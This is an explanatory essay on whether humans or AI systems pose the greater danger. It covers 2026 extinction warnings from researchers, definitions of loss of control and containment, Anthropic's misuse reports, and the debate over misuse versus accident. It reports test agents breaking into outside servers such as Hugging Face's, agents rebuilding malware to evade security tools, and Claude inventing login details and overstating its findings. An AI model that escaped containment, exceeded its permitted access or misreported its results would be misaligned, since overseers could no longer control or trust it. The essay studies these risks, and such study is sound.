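# Are People or AI Systems the Danger? The Dispute over Containing AI and Keeping It from Killing Humans

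## The dispute over whether people or AI systems are the danger

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm through the people who use, build or neglect it. It may also do harm through unwanted actions that a system takes by itself. Researchers, executives and officials disagree about which is the greater worry. On the human-threat view, the danger lies in people, such as a hacker or a careless company, while on the machine-action view, a system's own actions are a danger whatever the people around it intend.

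According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and within a decade the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would be unable to stop them. The question remained theoretical until 2026, when AI systems under test at several companies broke into the computers of outside organisations.

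### The warnings of September 2026 and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. In a thread on X, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the post passed 150 million views within days.

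Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making a system's behaviour and goals match what people intend. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out that the estimate is Hubinger's own and that Anthropic has not adopted it. Some coverage credits the 10% figure to Coxon, but the widely quoted post containing it is Hubinger's.

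Both men were talking about future systems. Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction at present, and that the worst current models could do is hack into something and damage infrastructure. Hubinger also called the risk from today's models low.

Other insiders agreed with them. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

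A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The columnist Michael Hiltzik argued in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that the supposedly rogue systems had remained under the control of human handlers, who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. He quoted Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who regards predictions of extinction as "prophecies" because each one rests on assumptions that nobody can test. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that the percentages were "absolutely unscientific" and the situation was "still controllable". Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* carried the interview.

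Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, took a more mixed position. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepted Coxon as a good source on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but doubted that those people know much about war, politics or anything else outside their technical field. He also complained that nobody in their camp has explained in convincing detail how a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill every human.

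The September statements seem to be strong evidence that fear inside the companies is sincere. Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by talking up Anthropic's product. But the statements seem to be weak evidence for any particular number, since Hubinger's post gives a figure without a calculation.

Coxon's complaint also fits neither camp neatly, because in his account an AI system does the killing, but people built it too fast because they were in a race. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he told the news site Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival. He feared that a company under pressure to race would start skipping steps in its oversight. This is structural risk, meaning risk that arises from incentives and competition rather than from one person's malice or one system's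 fault.

### The basic terms

Most of the argument concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that more than 100 specialists discussed, adds that agents adapt as they go and work with little or no human oversight. An agent's mistakes take effect directly because it can create files, act on websites and hand tasks to other agents, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

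Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. It need not involve hatred of humans, or any feeling at all. For example, a system is misaligned if it pursues a high test score by a method its developers would have forbidden.

Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect through isolation, restricted access or supervision. A common form is the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. A kill switch is any technical or legal means of suspending or shutting down a system in an emergency. Loss of control usually means that AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it.

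### Who intended the harm, and who chose the steps

The phrase "AI did it" conflates two questions: whether any human wanted the harm, and whether a human or the system chose the steps that caused it. The table gives one example for each combination of answers.

| | A person chose the harmful steps | The AI system chose the harmful steps |
|---|---|---|
| A person intended the harm | A user gets a model's help with research for a biological weapon, then builds and releases it | An army releases an autonomous weapon, which selects and kills combatants |
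| Nobody intended the harm | A doctor accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis and gives the wrong treatment | OpenAI's agents, during a test, break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |

Both examples of intended harm involve people misusing AI. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked people who tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. In the autonomous weapon example, a human still wants the deaths, but the weapon picks the victims, and a fault could make it kill people its owner wanted to spare.

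The doctor's mistake comes from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In such cases, a person still has the power to decide but uses it badly, and no AI system has escaped control.

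The machine-action view concerns harm that nobody intended and that results from steps an AI system chose. Such harm has more than one cause. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety research group Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which are failures without misalignment. They argue that malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment completely.

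In the table, "chose" means only that the program's output, not a person's instruction, determined the next step. It doesn't imply a mind. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Hiltzik quotes, objects to accounts of the Hugging Face attack in which "rogue" agents escape and scheme. She thinks such metaphors are misleading and blames the humans who failed to engineer safe testing conditions.

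Her point about blame shows that the table leaves out who made the harm possible. OpenAI had disabled guardrails before the attack, and Hiltzik concludes from cases like this that everything attributed to AI can be traced at some level to human activity. That is true of every cell in the table, since someone built the weapon and someone bought the diagnostic software. It therefore doesn't help a reader predict whether a system will take harmful steps that its operators did not foresee.

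### Two claims that often travel together

People who play down the danger from AI systems often claim both that people are the real danger and that a misbehaving system can always be contained. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, because the first is about where harm comes from and the second is about whether a remedy works.

Hiltzik argues that humans are the ones to watch and, citing researchers, that humans can control AI systems if they bother to.

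Someone else might agree that malicious people are the main threat and for that reason conclude that containment is hopeless, because anyone can download and run the numerical parameters of open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and note that people can tamper with them and use them without oversight. No company can isolate or switch off a copy on a criminal's own computer.

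People can also fear AI systems while trusting safeguards against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned on 12 September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He was warning about what the systems themselves might do, but his condition implies that safeguards could help. Coxon is more pessimistic about future systems. He told CNN that today's models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at the level that would lead to extinction, which implies that later ones might be.

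A person's answer can also depend on the time period. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who is prominent in AI safety, told AFP that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk over the next year or two. He fears extinction from later systems, which might come to treat humans as obstacles to their goals. Quoting only his near-term view would make him sound like a supporter of the human-threat view.

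The best-known expert statement on AI risk does little to settle whether people or AI systems are the danger. In 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not specify who or what would cause the extinction, so both people who feared terrorists with chatbots and people who feared a superintelligence could sign it.

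### What counts as losing control

"Loss of control" causes more confusion than any other term in the debate, because specialists use it for events of very different severity. The International AI Safety Report defines it narrowly, as one or more general-purpose systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If an agent left its sandbox and its developer shut it down the same afternoon, the event would not qualify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a study of emergency response, adopts this definition because it reserves the term for catastrophic and existential risks. The study notes that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction and could leave humanity alive but marginal.

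According to the report, current systems show early signs of some capabilities relevant to a loss of control, though not at levels that could enable one, and the risk's likelihood, nature and timing are "unusually ambiguous". These capabilities include evading oversight and executing long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The assessment covers systems from February 2026 or earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in July, so the assessment should not be treated as a judgment of the models involved.

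In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from the human side. They complain that most of the literature discusses loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, since the sun rises whatever anyone does.

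Control so defined has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals, and to reset them when circumstances change.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics.
- The goals of the parts, such as the departments of a company or the software it runs, must fit the goals of the whole.

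AI can damage any one of these without taking over anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. In the simplest version, each forgery comes from a program that did exactly what its user asked. The court can no longer tell true evidence from false, so it cannot reach its goal. Humans have lost control of something they care about, even though no AI has gained control of it. Chin and colleagues conclude from such cases that systems far below superintelligence can already cause a loss of control, and that this potential has existed for a long time.

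The swamped court has therefore lost control under Chin and colleagues' definition but not under the Safety Report's. Now suppose a program copies itself across the internet, nobody can remove it, and it hinders no one. The Safety Report's definition appears to cover this case. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people have lost much less, perhaps only the ability to achieve the goal of deleting the program. The difference matters for the larger dispute because someone who holds the human-threat view can readily accept the swamped court. Two people may both predict that humanity will lose control because of AI, while one expects forgers and lazy institutions and the other expects a system that nobody can stop.

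Broad definitions of loss of control can include minor incidents. A bill introduced in the US Senate by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines the term to include a system deviating from rules its operators have set. Read literally, that covers the Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy, which Chin and colleagues mention as an example of misaligned goals. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead to false alarms and make people sceptical of serious cases.

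They propose their own scale with three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss follows the economic threshold that the US government uses to classify an event as national in scale. An agent's break-in at one company would normally be a deviation, while the extinction that Hubinger gave odds on would be strict loss of control.

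## The view that people are the danger

Some people who see humans as the danger worry about malicious users, such as spies, fraudsters and terrorists, who could use a capable tool for their own purposes. Others worry about the AI companies, which they accuse of encouraging risky behaviour in their systems, failing to supervise it and then profiting from the alarm.

### AI as a tool in somebody's hands

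Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made this case in *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*, published by Project Syndicate in August 2024. People can use any technology for good or bad, he argued, so what ultimately matters is who controls it, what they want and which regulations bind them. In his view, the debate about AI safety treats AI as if it were a person and so focuses on the wrong issues.

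The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a similar argument at greater length in a reply to Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Tegmark had warned that humans might soon share the planet with more intelligent "minds" that cared little about them. The Project answered that only living things have values, so people must tell a machine what to care about and how much. In its view, greater intelligence would not change this, because a more intelligent program still serves an objective that somebody else set. A machine could act against its programming only if it became alive, which would mean programming itself, reproducing, and surviving without energy and materials supplied by people. The Project thinks engineers are no closer to this than in 1950, and that governments worried about a competing life form should watch biotechnology laboratories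 instead.

The Project applies the argument even to autonomous weapons. In 2020, AI-powered drones attacked soldiers in Libya's civil war, and according to a UN report the drones needed no data link to an operator. No human makes the final decision to kill in such an attack. But people built the drone and wrote the description of its targets, so the Project holds them responsible for the deaths, including unintended ones. It compares a drone that kills the wrong people to a train or car that gets out of control.

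The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, also worries more about people who send AI on destructive missions than about AI itself, but for different reasons. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if one did attack, people could fight back with comparably powerful systems. The first reason conflicts with the Internet Governance Project's view that machines never have values of their own, since an AI that came to value humanity because it was intelligent would have a value that nobody had given it.

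People may also become a danger sooner than AI systems do. The forum post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, written before the release of GPT-4, argues that AI improves in steps and that each step soon reaches the public, so people will have systems that can do great harm on request before any system can do great harm unasked. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, had suggested a 15% chance of catastrophe through loss of control if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. The post contends that this figure rests on the unstated assumption that humanity first survives the deliberate misuse of weaker systems. If the chance of surviving that period is *s*, the overall chance of a later loss-of-control catastrophe is 0.15 × *s*.

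The post puts the result "well below 5%", partly because work against misuse might also reduce misalignment or slow research down. If survival were the only factor, *s* would have to be less than one in three, which is a very pessimistic view of misuse. A commenter objected that misuse can prevent humanity from reaching the later danger only if it is itself a catastrophe on that scale, and doubted that AI short of superintelligence could cause one. The timing argument is convincing about which danger comes first, but much less so about which is larger.

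### The charge against the companies

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. They objected that the phrase "risk from AI" suggests a rogue machine and leaves out people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely to do what a rogue AI might do, and much earlier.

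Lazar and colleagues mainly criticized the executives who had signed. They wrote that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from people who use their control of a technology to accumulate wealth and power, and that the leaders of AI companies are best placed to do that. The regulations those leaders proposed against future rogue systems would also strengthen their position. Lazar and colleagues ultimately asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems built.

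Lazar and colleagues also set the signatories a test of sincerity. Anyone who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. In 2023 most signatories could answer that the danger was some way off, as the article supposed. That is harder to say now that Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. Coxon arguably passed the test when he resigned. Hubinger stayed, but his job is to reduce the danger. Someone can fail the test and still be right about the risk, because it measures whether people act on their beliefs.

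Michael Hiltzik makes a more ordinary charge in the Los Angeles Times, that the companies encouraged their systems' behaviour and then looked away. How far negligence explains the break-ins of 2026 depends on the details of each incident. Hiltzik also cites the United States' bombing of a primary school at the outset of the Iran war, which killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls. According to Hiltzik, the military had relied on AI to identify the school as a target. A US admiral has said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. On Hiltzik's account, the bombing resembles the case of the doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis, but with far more deaths.

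Hiltzik also suspects the companies of what he calls "doom-bragging", or advertising a product by claiming that it is terrifyingly powerful. Reuters and the Financial Times had reported that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock offering contained a warning of "existential risks to humanity". Hiltzik thought the company might be boasting, or trying to draw investors' attention away from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. But he allowed that the warning might also be prudent, because Amodei had already said such things in public and leaving them out would raise questions.

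Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, that the problem goes deeper than advertising because the AI industry has set the terms on which everyone else discusses AI. He says the industry draws on old stories about intelligent machines and on a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that the men look even more brilliant if their inventions could kill everyone. Together with the idea that technical progress is unstoppable, these stories produce what Ball calls "narrative capture". He was dismayed that journalists had repeated Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings without asking where such claims come from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. He quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who has complained about "how expertise is being constructed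 in this news cycle".

The charge that talk of doom serves the industry is plausible for some proposals, since a costly licensing scheme could keep small competitors out. It seems weaker as an explanation for why people say AI might kill everyone, which Coxon gave up shares to say. Such talk may also hurt the companies' public image. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research survey, dated 9 September, in which 64% of respondents thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, though he notes that critics have accused Blue Rose of asking leading questions about AI. Even so, it's hard to see why a company about to sell shares would want to encourage that opinion.

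A related complaint is that talk of future extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to another of Acemoglu's articles, compares this to arguing that nobody needs to worry about climate change causing famine in 2100 because it is already causing wildfires. The comparison works against anyone who treats present harm as evidence that future harm won't happen, but it doesn't answer Lazar and colleagues, whose claim was about priorities. They accepted that future systems might pose extreme risks, but thought that a society unable to deal with today's problems would be unlikely to cope with those risks.

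### What Anthropic's investigators found

Most of this section's detailed public evidence about malicious users comes from Anthropic, which investigates people who misuse Claude. In mid-September 2025 it detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

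The campaign attracted attention because people did so little of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People still made the major decisions about which targets to attack, when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and which stolen data to keep. They also had to deceive Claude by telling it that it was doing defensive security work.

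Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, hackers of every kind had adopted GTG-1002's method. A group Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it without waiting for a person. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective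 ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In most of the cyber operations, AI systems carried out or coordinated the attack, while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

Six further cases concerned conventional weapons. Three of the groups were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude instead of human software engineers to write guidance software, and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. A Russian team designed a swarm of attack drones whose onboard AI model could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Anthropic saw the team test its software in simulation and on real circuit boards, but reported no use in combat.

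The five biology cases are harder to interpret. They include a plan to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, for work at a military research institute, and a project on how bird flu adapts to mammals. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It considers the cases evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access rules, but not that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. Its filters blocked the chikungunya requests and limited the bird flu researcher to weak models, which gave mostly clerical help. Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

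A Chinese app studio ran a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised matches with real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas, all powered by Claude, talked with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep talking. The studio hired real people for video calls so that users would not become suspicious.

These cases show that misuse is common and that AI lets small groups do work that used to need many skilled people. They don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and can see only what happens on its own systems. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This gives a slightly better idea of scale, but only for one company and one kind of harm.

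Anthropic also has interests at stake. A news story carried by WDBO noted that the September report appeared two days after Coxon resigned, while the company was planning an autumn stock offering. The September report also accuses Chinese rivals of copying Claude and recommends that companies offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. Anyone who dismisses warnings of extinction because AI companies benefit from them should be equally suspicious of this evidence for the human-threat view. It seems better to examine the details of both the warnings and the evidence.

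### Whether AI helps a novice in the laboratory

In the most feared form of misuse, a person without training builds a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this fear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received no protocols or instructions about which materials to use. The models ran without the usual safety filters. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

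The main measure, fixed in advance, was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Here is what the researchers assumed when they planned the trial, what outside forecasters predicted, and what happened.

| Completed the three central tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
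| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four novices completed the sequence with AI and five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759). So the trial provides no evidence that AI helped them.

The trial also doesn't give strong evidence that AI was useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and generally got further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the success rate, to 2.62.

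AI helped novices much more in tests done on a computer than in the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial noted in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI probably helped less in the laboratory because the work there requires manual skill and the ability to recognise a bad answer. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

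The models used in the trial are now several generations old, which limits what anyone can conclude from it today. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and Anthropic says it can no longer give the assurance about its current models that it gave about those of 2025. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement.

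The evidence supports a narrower worry than the usual one that chatbots will help terrorists. The documented cases mostly involve people who already had skills, equipment or state backing, and who used AI to work faster and on a larger scale. There is still no evidence that AI enables an untrained person to make bioweapons, although the best test of this is out of date.

### From human responsibility to human danger

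Acemoglu, the Internet Governance Project and Hiltzik say different things, but one can combine them into a single argument for watching people and not machines:

1. An AI system has no aims except those that people give it.
2. Whenever an AI system does harm, therefore, some person chose the harm or failed to prevent it.
3. That person is responsible.
4. So the danger lies in people, and they are the ones who need watching.

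The second premise is nearly always true, because "chose the harm or failed to prevent it" covers almost everything that can go wrong with a machine. That breadth is also its weakness, because it covers a person who wants a harm, a person who carelessly allows it and a person who merely built something years earlier, though only the first chose it. GTG-1002's operators chose the harm, since they wanted those organisations' secrets and approved each major step toward getting them. But neither they nor Anthropic chose to have Claude invent login details. In this instance the error protected the victims. If a similar error had led Claude into the wrong organisation's computers, that organisation would have suffered an attack that no person had decided on, even though people were directing the operation.

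The first premise has a problem too, because "give" is ambiguous. People do set the objective, in training or in an instruction. But the Internet Governance Project assumes that a system will pursue what its makers had in mind, and a misaligned system does not. A system can seek a high test score by forbidden means without being alive or rebelling against its program, because it is following its training to a result that the trainers failed to foresee. The Project partly concedes this when it compares a killer drone to a runaway train, since nobody intends a train crash and engineers study the brakes as well as the drivers.

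The third premise can be true without supporting the conclusion, because who must answer for a harm is a separate question from what caused it, and the two can have different remedies. If a dog bites a child, the owner may owe compensation even though the dog did the biting. With autonomous weapons, it may not even be clear who must answer. Mekelberg, an international relations scholar who agrees that technology is morally neutral, asks who would be responsible for a lethal mistake, and his candidates range from the person who wrote the software to the whole of society. Even if a legal system settled that question, the next weapon might still make the same mistake.

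Even someone who fears only criminals has reason to care how an AI model behaves, because a model, unlike a hammer, can sometimes refuse a job. Acemoglu wants attention on who controls AI and what their objectives are. But Anthropic found that in technical fields with both good and bad uses it could not reliably identify a user's intent, since a request about a toxin looks much the same from a drug developer and a poisoner. Checking who the user is may help, but much of the defence against misuse consists of changing what the system will do. The bird flu researcher got little help because the stronger models were closed to that kind of work. The dating apps worked because Claude stayed in its role in effectively all of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where the harm had come up in its own reasoning.

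Part of the argument is still sound and important. People decide whether to build these systems, where to connect them and how closely to supervise them, and most documented harm so far began with someone who wanted it. The argument's only mistake is to conclude that because people are responsible, the system's own behaviour is not a danger.

### The dispute over the categories

Some researchers think that asking whether people or machines are the danger is a poor way to divide the subject. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) argued that both labels are misleading. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.) "Accident" makes the outcome sound unpredictable, when developers have had plenty of warning. "Misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Most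 people are only somewhat selfish, so they will accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

Krueger therefore believes that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Each company that burns fuel benefits from it and adds only slightly to a shared problem, but together they can cause a disaster that none of them wants. A commenter traced the term to a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who asked how a technology changes the situation in which people act. For example, it might force a choice between safety and performance, or make a competition look winner-take-all. Coxon had a similar fear about companies that skip steps in a race. The idea of structural risk also fits Lazar and colleagues' complaint better than their phrase "rogue human" does, because an executive can respond to ordinary incentives without being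 rogue.

The replies to Krueger were partly about whether the word "accident" implies that no one is to blame. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the field, mentioned that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident had assigned plenty of blame. Shah thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

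Rob Bensinger defended the distinction between terrible things AGI might do that its developers intended and terrible things it might do that they did not intend. He considered these very natural concepts, whatever anyone calls them. He counted a case as unintended if someone tries to become dictator with an AI system but fails to align it, because the would-be dictator's wishes then have no influence on what the system does. He also thought labels such as "recklessness" were unwise. Researchers who don't feel reckless will conclude that the warning is about somebody else, and everyone will end up discussing developers' psychology when they should be examining the AI's properties.

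Byrnes added a good practical reason to keep the distinction and use two words for it. When he tells people that AGI might kill everyone even though the people who turned it on didn't want that, they often assume he means a villain would do it on purpose, even after he corrects them many times.

Krueger replied that intentions are less definite than this suggests. Byrnes himself had given the example of two countries at war that each tell an AGI to win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. He agreed that this was neither misuse nor an accident in his sense, since each system did what its side had asked. He also granted that "accident versus misuse" is a poor way to divide the whole subject. But he still thought such cases were exceptions, and that a power-seeking AGI that killed everyone would plainly be doing something its makers never wanted.

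Bensinger's distinction and Krueger's seem compatible because they address different questions. Structural pressure can explain why a company released a system too early. Whether the company wanted what the system then did is a separate question that also matters for prevention. A treaty that slowed the race would help with the early release, but engineers would still need a way to predict what the system will do.

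In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that people use AI systems directly while the systems are tools, but once they are agents, a person will misuse one by telling it to do something by itself. From then on, the harmful process looks much the same as if the system had started it alone. Similar technical work applies to both, such as monitoring what the system does and finding inputs that suddenly change its behaviour.

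Ngo thinks the categories mislead governments too. People classify biological weapons as misuse and think of terrorists, who might benefit if companies released their models openly. But the worst such weapons have probably come from states, which will have the best AI whatever companies do. Open models might help defenders against a state attacker. He prefers the term "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. A terrorist cell or a law-breaking corporation could be one. He argues that outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

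The GTG-1002 case partly supports him. An investigator who watched only the network traffic would have seen fast, automated intrusions, and the defence would have been the same whoever had ordered them. But the definition leaves out a lot. The doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis is not grabbing power, and an agent that breaks into a server to raise its test score may not be either.

How to stop the harm can also depend on who took the first step, which Ngo would ignore. When people direct the attack from customer accounts, the company can ban the accounts and tell the police. This does not always work. After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya requests in May 2026, the platform's operator was back within days. When the company's own agent starts the attack during a test, the company has no customer to ban and has to find out why the agent did it and whether it will do it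 again.

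## The view that AI can be contained or switched off

In a BBC radio talk in 1951, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not claim that this would work, and thought humans ought to feel humbled even if it did. Today people commonly answer worries about AI by saying that it can be switched off. They usually point out that AI systems depend on humans to keep running, and some add that a very intelligent system would know this.

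### Machines that need people

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that AI needs electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains, many of them fragile. If people cut the power, disable the cooling or disconnect the network, then in most scenarios the machine stops, according to the essay. SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, similarly argues that humans supply the power, hardware and maintenance almost around the clock, so if they are unhappy with an AI, they turn it off. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own electricity, parts and guarded warehouse, but thinks nobody is close to building one.

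The Live Science essay also suggests that a genuine superintelligence might recognise that it depends on humanity, at least for the foreseeable future, and that destroying the industry that supports it would be self-defeating. It might also realise that it knows the physical world only second-hand, through text, video and audio, and so act cautiously. The author admits this is speculation.

If AI needs electricity, people can stop it by cutting the power. A separate argument is that AI has a reason not to attack people if it knows that it needs them, even when nobody can stop it. This second argument seems much weaker. An occupying army that depends on local farmers for food has a reason to spare them, but not to leave when they ask. The argument also covers only systems capable of working out what they depend on. Live Science expresses more concern about "incomplete intelligences" that pursue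 narrow objectives with access to critical infrastructure, and these might do harm because they don't recognize that they need people.

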